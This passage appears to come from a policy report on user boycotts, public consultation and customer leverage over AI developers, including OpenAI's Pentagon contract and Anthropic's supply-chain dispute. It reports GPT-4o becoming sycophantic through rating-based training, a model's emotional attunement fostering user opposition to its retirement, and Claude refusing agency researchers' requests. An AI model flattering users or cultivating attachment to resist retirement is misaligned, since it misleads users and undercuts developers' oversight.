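| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law | "Consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" |
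| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with purchased personal data |
| Military intelligence agencies | Not excluded | The Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | None |

The rule on purchased data is the most specific gain. US agencies can buy records of people's movements, browsing and finances from commercial brokers. The original wording covered only "private information", so it might have let the military analyse those records with OpenAI's models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance language "a significant improvement" but said it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

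Other lawyers were less impressed because of two qualifications in the new text. The first is "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, says this could either limit the ban or reinforce it. She thinks it refers to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets for itself. If so, the clause may permit any surveillance that government lawyers consider legal, and they have sometimes interpreted laws broadly. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one such law, as Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*.

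The second qualification is "intentionally". EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the government has long described its surveillance of Americans as incidental to that of foreigners. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

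Laperruque also asks whether the ban covers searches of data the military already holds, because the government has maintained that only collecting data counts as surveillance. He considers the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful, but notes that other military units might run searches for them. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe the exclusion was in the contract. Carson isn't neutral, because he co-founded a super PAC partly funded by Anthropic, but the contract language that OpenAI published doesn't contain the exclusion.

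Even a clear promise is worth little if nobody can enforce it in time. Tillipman explains that a contractor in a dispute with the government must usually keep working and seek money afterwards, which can take months or years. If OpenAI signed a more flexible kind of agreement, known as an "other transaction", the usual law on contract disputes doesn't apply and the company has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI didn't disclose which kind it signed. It says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the misuse would already have happened.

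OpenAI argues that its technical controls are a better safeguard. It provides the models only through the cloud, uses automated classifiers to detect forbidden requests, and involves staff with security clearance in the work. Tillipman agrees that these controls may be the most meaningful protection, since they could block a forbidden use as it happens. But the contract language OpenAI released doesn't settle what happens if the controls block something the Pentagon considers lawful.

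OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if those rules later change. Bullock thought this was plausible for surveillance law, but said the Pentagon could rewrite its own policies on autonomous weapons whenever it wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* questions whether the contract holds the Pentagon to the law as it stood at signing at all, because contracts don't usually do that.

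### Did the boycott cause the amendment?

Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote during the Saturday question session that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". Her colleague Boaz Barak said that the agreement already ruled out analysing such data, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. By Monday the company had agreed on wording that explicitly addressed purchased data. OpenAI presents this as a clarification, and on Barak's reading it was, but the company probably would not have reopened a three-day-old agreement if nobody had complained.

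The amendment's content suggests that OpenAI was responding to critics other than the boycotters. Purchased data had been a major sticking point in Anthropic's negotiations, and sceptics had questioned OpenAI's executives about it over the weekend. QuitGPT had attacked the whole agreement, along with Brockman's donations and the company's connection to ICE. The amendment kept the agreement and did not address the donations or the connection to ICE.

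Altman had particular reason to worry about his own staff. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some criticised the deal under their own names. One of them, the alignment researcher Leo Gao, called the contract's apparent restrictions "window dressing". Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were meant to calm employees. Altman first published his explanation of the amendment as a message to them.

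Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, citing the staff letter and the boycott together without separating their effects, so we can say only that the users probably added to the urgency. OpenAI had seen only a weekend of uninstalls when it agreed to the new wording, so it was more likely reacting to the publicity and to what might follow than to revenue it had already lost. This would fit King's finding that boycotts work mainly through press coverage.

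The concession was also easy to make. Altman asked for the change himself, and the Pentagon accepted it. One of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Moderate pressure may be enough to win a change that the other party to the contract doesn't mind, but it probably would not have made OpenAI give up the contract.

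The concession did little to quiet OpenAI's critics. Uninstalls rose by another 8% on 3 March, the day after the announcement, and QuitGPT kept recruiting, so the company had less reason to concede again.

### What a lost user costs

If all 2.5 million people in the campaign's count had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or $600 million a year. That is under 3% of the annualised revenue of more than $20 billion that its chief financial officer gave for 2025, and about 4.6% of the $13.1 billion that MediaPost says it reportedly generated over the whole year. The real loss must have been smaller, because many of the 2.5 million had only signed up or shared a post. If one in ten had cancelled a $20 subscription, the loss would have been $60 million a year, or less than 0.3% of the annualised figure.

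Supporters of the boycott argued that OpenAI was too fragile to ignore even modest losses. The Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* noted that the company was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026. An extra $600 million would have increased that loss by only about 4%, but OpenAI also needed investors to keep expecting growth. Scott Galloway, a marketing expert whose allied campaign Resist and Unsubscribe targets several technology companies, hoped that fairly few cancellations could noticeably slow subscription growth and so reduce the companies' market value.

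OpenAI plans to grow so fast that a single wave of cancellations would hardly affect its revenue. MediaPost cites a projection of $280 billion in revenue by 2030, which would require growth of about 85% a year from 2025. At that pace, OpenAI would make up a 3% loss in less than three weeks. A boycott would worry investors more if it kept new customers away month after month. That possibility became more important in June, when news outlets reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

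Most free users have even less to withhold, and OpenAI may save money when they leave, because every answer uses computing power. Suppose, using invented figures, that a free user costs $1 a month to serve and brings in 50 cents from advertising, which OpenAI introduced in early 2026. The company loses $6 a year on that user but may still want to keep them. If there is a 5% chance that the user will later pay $20 a month for a year, the expected revenue is $12, which more than covers the loss. A free user's departure therefore matters mainly to a developer that expects to turn free users into paying customers.

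The number of people leaving could also matter if departures encouraged others to leave. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* cites a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which committed minorities tried to change conventions that groups of 20 people had settled on. Minorities below 25% failed, but at 25% the whole group switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users would be at least 225 million people, about 90 times the campaign's count in March. The comparison is loose because people who share a convention need each other to change, whereas anyone can switch chatbots alone.

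### Switching, and where people go

QuitGPT's organisers believed that successful boycotts are "narrow and easy", and theirs asked people to give up one product that had several close substitutes. Resist and Unsubscribe asked much more of them. Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted that it would work, because large technology companies are part of so many daily activities.

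The appeal reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the cost of switching from ChatGPT as "essentially zero", which is roughly true for people who ask a chatbot occasional questions. Regular users may have years of conversations to export, and a model that has stored details about their work and preferences will give them more useful answers than one that hasn't. Rivals have an incentive to make switching easier, and Anthropic had recently added a tool for importing these details into Claude.

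People also get used to a product. In a survey described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), ChatGPT users rated its interface and how well it fitted into their work as more important reasons for using it than better answers. Claude scored substantially lower than ChatGPT on interface and speed, so some people who tried it in March may have found it less convenient.

Leaving is harder for organisations because they build software around a particular model. The person who posted the boycott appeal on the forum disclosed that their organisation, OneDay Health, had received free credits from OpenAI and was still using an OpenAI model in a tool for clinical decisions.

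Easy switching also makes a boycott's effect harder to measure. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that ChatGPT was already losing ground because of advertising, stronger competitors and the ease of trying them. Some people who left in March might have left anyway, and the agreement may only have affected when they did.

Customers who leave may switch to a developer that behaves no better. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that QuitGPT recommended Claude and Google's Gemini, along with less familiar services that it considered more private or open. Claude suited people who objected specifically to surveillance of Americans or to fully autonomous weapons, since Anthropic had refused to allow either, but it was a poor choice for anyone who objected to military AI in general. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the US military was using Claude to propose targets in Iran.

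The Pentagon, too, had alternatives to OpenAI. Altman told his staff that at least one other developer, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the military "We'll do whatever you want". If a boycott had forced OpenAI to give up the contract, the work might have gone to a company that imposed fewer limits. QuitGPT was already telling its supporters not to use xAI's chatbot, Grok, so they would have had little business left to take away from xAI.

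## Are users and the public heard when they complain or are consulted?

QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT, but OpenAI kept the military contract that the campaign objected to. Users who stayed and complained have had more success, at least for a time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people, and in August it restored GPT-4o days after removing it. Developers have also asked members of the public how AI models should behave, but the developers still decide how to use the answers.

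### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o for most users, and apparently meant the removal to be permanent. Wu notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Users began complaining under the hashtag #Keep4o within hours. Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and made GPT-4o available again as a "legacy" option. Only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

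The evidence of influence is stronger for GPT-4o than for the Pentagon amendment, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the model and then brought it back. OpenAI (2026) attributed the reversal to subscribers who said they needed more time to move creative work to another model, and who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". There is no sign that a regulator or a large customer also wanted the model back.

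The demand was easy to meet because the protesters wanted one named model, which OpenAI already had, and GPT-5 could remain the default for everyone else. In terms of the bargaining rule, the concession required little of OpenAI and would satisfy most of the people complaining, some of whom had monthly ChatGPT subscriptions they could have cancelled.

### Who protested, and why

Two studies have examined what the protesters wrote on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One person who used the model as a creative partner called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

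The study also examined why private disappointment became a public campaign. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). Just over half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also used the language of rights. The study concludes that the way OpenAI removed the model helped turn grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, but complaining that a company took away a choice is already close to claiming a right, so the two kinds of language might appear together whatever started the protest.

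Wu followed the hashtag for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories Wu had written. Nearly 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and a post could count under two reasons. Among these posts, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

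These results make it hard to dismiss the protest as pure grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, suggests interpreting it as a reaction to a broken attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss", but many of the people Wu counted complained about capability or about how OpenAI had treated them. Their complaints about capability may still have been mistaken, and neither study of the posts shows what ordinary users thought. The average account in Wu's collection posted about ten times, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag.

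### Why OpenAI retired it anyway

The protesters got GPT-4o back, but selecting it did not guarantee that ChatGPT would use it throughout a conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it in the conversations they wanted it for.

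On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The other was that its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had warmer personalities and more ways to adjust them. OpenAI said the earlier complaints had "directly shaped" these changes.

Of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, 0.1% would be 900,000 people, although fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI included them in the total and one user in twenty paid (an assumed figure for illustration), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, which is still a small minority.

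The second wave of protest was bigger than the first. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, but OpenAI didn't give in again. In August, the reaction had surprised the company in the week of a major launch. By February, it knew how few people used the model and could estimate what it would lose by refusing. It also had stronger reasons to retire the model. OpenAI had listed less "emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o, and a member of its technical staff who posts as roon had written that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Families had also begun to sue over harm to users.

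The first protest therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months and, if OpenAI's account is right, led to some features of later models. Users who still wanted GPT-4o had a few ways to keep something like it. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the latest version from its API, the service through which programmers use its models, but left a version from November 2024. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own substitutes before the deadline. Few protesters seem to have put much effort into leaving, though, since only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

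### When users reward flattery

Users also influence a model by rating its answers. Developers collect people's judgments about which of several answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of such judgments and can pick up unwanted tendencies from them, including sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them).

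OpenAI released a noticeably sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained publicly the following month that it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that previously limited flattery. A small trial had suggested that users liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

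Users' ratings helped make OpenAI's model more flattering, and their public complaints then helped get it withdrawn. The two kinds of feedback measure different things. Someone who asks about a bad business plan may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it, and a year later regret having believed the answer. By then the rating has entered the training data, and the user has no button to retract it.

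This complicates the #Keep4o protest, because the model its supporters defended still had a reputation for trying to please, though it was not the withdrawn April version. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned to its users can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first reactions to the switch, suggests that regulators who want to control such behaviour must act before many people become attached.

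But a developer could use the same argument to ignore any complaint from people who like its product. It would do better to consider what each complaint is about. Users can usually tell when a new model has broken a working routine or when two weeks' notice was too short. They are less able to judge whether months of agreeable conversation have done them good, so OpenAI needs evidence other than satisfaction to answer that question.

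### The public constitution of 2023

Complaints come from people upset enough to complain, whereas a consultation can recruit people who resemble the wider population, including those with no strong feelings about the product.

By 2023, Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of written principles about how the model should answer. That year, it partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, to find out what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the partners collected the public's preferences and then trained a model on them.

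They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. These people used Polis, a website where participants read short statements about a subject, vote to agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements for others to vote on. Participants can't reply to one another, which prevents a few talkative people from dominating. Anthropic reported that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or impossible to implement.

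Polis also sorts participants into groups by how they vote. Here it found two groups, which agreed on most statements. The researchers favoured statements that had support in both, so the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form training required. For example, they turned a statement that AI should give balanced information into an instruction to choose the response that gave the most balanced information.

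Training followed Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, revises it, and then learns from the revised version. Next, an AI system picks the answer in each pair that better fits the principles. Those choices train a reward model, which steers the chatbot as described above. The public's principles thus partly replaced the individual ratings usually used in training.

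Anthropic trained a second model on its own constitution for comparison. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, for example to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well in tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious subjects, it more often tried to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

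The experiment showed that a developer could use public input to train a model without making it less capable, but it had a limited effect on Anthropic's products. The public had written a whole constitution, and Anthropic chose which part to use. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

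The Model Spec is OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, a published document on how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August 2025, it published the results of a survey in *Collective alignment*.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw between five and 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec.

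To find where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, the researchers had GPT-5 Thinking, an AI model, rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If it counts agreement on pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later study does, a random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on human preferences. Its rankings may have matched participants' rankings partly because of that training, even where the Model Spec didn't settle the matter.

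The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policies and product plans.

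OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, gives these outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or topic | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individually targeted persuasion on a large scale |
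| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended this, but wanted more research and safeguards first |

OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which fit what the Model Spec already meant, from changes of principle. The adopted proposal in the table is a clarification. The request for tailored political content would have changed a principle, and OpenAI refused it despite considerable support. The erotica proposal had public support but also matched the company's own plans, so if OpenAI eventually allows it, that will be weak evidence that the public influenced the decision.

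The company returned to the same material in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 requests. The 2025 participants rated the criteria and wrote many of them. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, mutually compatible criteria for each request.

In a new test, 982 people ranked fresh answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the group's combined ranking better than they matched individual preferences, agreeing with about three-quarters of its comparisons.

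In one request, an imaginary manager wanted to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without being sued. Some participants wanted the model to object on moral grounds, and others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. Both criteria appear in the full collection, but neither is in the short version, which keeps a warning about legal penalties and a challenge to the stereotype. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also say the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's, so publishing them doesn't commit the company to anything.

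### Who controls a consultation?

Before most of these exercises, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed 12 people about public participation in commercial AI laboratories, nine from companies and three outside experts. The interviewees generally thought participation was worthwhile, but described it as expensive and scattered among separate teams. Some worried about exploiting participants. Companies also had no incentive to be open about using public participation. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the laboratories.

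Sherry Arnstein's "ladder", devised for town planning, ranks forms of participation on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to control by citizens at the top, with consultation and partnership in between. The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises belong around consultation, because people gave their views and the companies decided.

Both companies were more open than the interviews suggested. OpenAI released its data and said which kinds of proposal it had refused and why. But it controlled the process at every stage. It wrote the requests that participants saw, required them to read English, and warned that it was less likely to change the rules it ranked highest. It also didn't check that it had understood participants by showing them the final proposals. The questions were about how a chatbot should answer, so participants had no opportunity to say whether OpenAI should release a more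 powerful model, sell it to the military or retire GPT-4o.

Some of the difficulty in consulting people is hard to avoid with general-purpose models. A hospital that wants to use AI for appointments can consult its patients and staff, because it knows who they are and what the system will do. Groves and colleagues found that participation works best when the context is this clear. A frontier developer's product might affect almost anyone in almost any setting, so someone has to decide whom to consult and about what.

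A binding public vote, the obvious remedy, would create other problems. OpenAI points out that its participants judged answers in isolation. Someone might reasonably vote to allow erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional reliance. A person who wants help with a tailored political message may also see no harm in it, although giving everyone the same permission could allow large-scale manipulation. If only users could vote, other people harmed by their choices would have no say. Users who clicked to approve flattering answers might also vote for them.

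These objections apply more to quick polls than to public decision-making in general. A citizens' jury, for example, would give a small representative group time to hear from experts and debate trade-offs before making recommendations. A developer could also promise in advance to respond publicly to every recommendation and to check with the participants that it had understood them correctly. The developer would still make the final decision, but it would find inconvenient recommendations harder to ignore.

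### Withholding data

Users give developers data as well as opinions, and some campaigners hope to use that data as leverage. In a data strike, people delete their data or stop a company from training on it, which is supposed to make the company's future models worse. People can also give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer, in the hope of improving its models. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (Vincent, 2026) calls this conscious data contribution. If enough people take part, the company should prefer changing its conduct to losing the data.

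Vincent thinks this has become easier to do but harder to do effectively. Most chatbot data is text, which people can export easily, and a capable AI system can help its user switch to another. But models now learn from so much data that one person's contribution hardly matters. One person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% when the data set covers ten people, but by only a thousandth of a percentage point, to use Vincent's invented figure, when it covers ten million.

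Even a large data strike might do little damage. If all 2.5 million people in QuitGPT's March count had withheld their conversations, OpenAI would have lost the data of about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The other users would still ask about most of the same subjects. Developers can also buy data or generate it with their own models. Deleting a conversation doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from it, so the strike wouldn't affect the company until it trained another model.

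Small groups are more likely to be heard if they know something rare. As developers sell their models for more specialised work, they need experts to supply examples and judge whether the answers are right. If only ten people understand an industrial process well enough to do this, they could bargain over their help, much as employees with scarce skills can. Ordinary users lack this bargaining power, even in their millions, because developers can easily find people to say whether they enjoyed a conversation.

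For ordinary users, a strike could even backfire. If people who dislike flattery are the most likely to stop sharing their conversations and ratings, the developer would learn from the remaining users, who like flattery more, and its next model might flatter users further. Hirschman had a similar worry about the Nigerian railways, which stopped hearing from their most critical customers when those customers left.

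## What can large buyers, investors and insurers demand?

A company that spends millions of dollars a year with a developer can write its demands into a contract, whereas the users who wanted GPT-4o back had to campaign for it in public. Such a customer can negotiate before it signs, ask for evidence that the developer keeps its promises, and move its work to a rival without persuading others to do the same. Anthropic warned investors that it would depend on a "limited number of customers for the foreseeable future", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

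### What business customers obtain

Business customers already get better terms than individuals. OpenAI trains its models on ordinary users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but trains on business customers' data only if they opt in. Some businesses can also arrange for OpenAI to store none of their requests. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, but OpenAI had no stored conversations to keep for customers with zero-retention agreements.

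Large customers also receive independent auditors' reports on how a developer protects their data. Since late 2023, the main developers have offered them indemnities, promises to cover the cost if someone sues the customer for copyright infringement over a model's output. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model from its API, whereas people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT got 15 days' notice before its final retirement.

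All these terms protect the customer. None limits what the developer trains next or sets tests a model must pass before release, and no commercial customer is publicly known to have obtained a term that does. Contracts are usually private, so there may be exceptions, but customers have little incentive to seek such terms. A bank loses money if a chatbot leaks its records, but not if the same model helps a stranger build a weapon, and it may be eager to buy a more capable version.

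### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In the best-documented case of a customer trying to change a developer's safeguards, the customer wanted them removed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules were already looser for military users than for the public. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

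That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions so that the military and its contractors could use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include wording similar to "for all lawful uses".

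Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the military. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

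The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter confirming the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, and applied only to customers who used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

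With these measures, the Pentagon could try to take away Anthropic's business with other customers, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The original contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In its first court filings, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

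### The arguments on each side

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* described current models as "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and Amodei said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve their reliability. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore not be enough, because the law might let an agency assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable.

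Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier should hold a veto over the military, and that others had never raised them. A democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical technology. A commander can't base a plan on a tool that might become unavailable during an operation.

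The practical argument is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see directly how the military was using the model. Claude could still refuse a request because of how it was trained, but so could any supplier's model, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. In any case, the Pentagon could have dealt with the uncertainty by buying from someone else, without stopping contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

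### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
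| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Errors that harmed Anthropic | Harmless errors |
| Result | Designation and most related bans unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and fair procedure. She said the officials had not behaved as if they really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger. Immediately after the bans, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". By August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin concluded that the officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

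The appeals court judges were more deferential to the government. In April they refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, contrasting financial harm to one company with the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

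Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. They held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law even if it means no harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malice.

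The evidence of refusals looks weak. According to Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. The majority's reading of the statute is harder to dismiss, because "any person" is plainly broader than "adversary". The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same record about the reason for the designation. Anthropic had refused a contract term and publicly explained why, so the refusal and the criticism are hard to separate. But the refusal alone would have justified ending a contract, and the measures announced in February went well beyond that.

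The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain but can't enforce the wider bans. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation and related measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Under the surviving designation, contractors must remove Anthropic's products when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

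Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### When a buyer wants fewer safeguards

The Pentagon's power as a customer did loosen Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic had already written more permissive rules for the military than for the public, and it then gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before anyone threatened to blacklist it. It refused only where it thought conceding would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Under the bargaining rule, the harm from conceding there was so great that even a very large threatened loss didn't change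 the company's decision.

Anthropic may also have overestimated the loss, or at least its lawyers had reason to describe the worst case. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but the designation didn't cripple the company. A smaller developer with fewer other customers might have had to give in.

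The Pentagon had less need to win the argument because other developers wanted its business. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of the ban. It now says its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but lawyers dispute how much the wording achieves.

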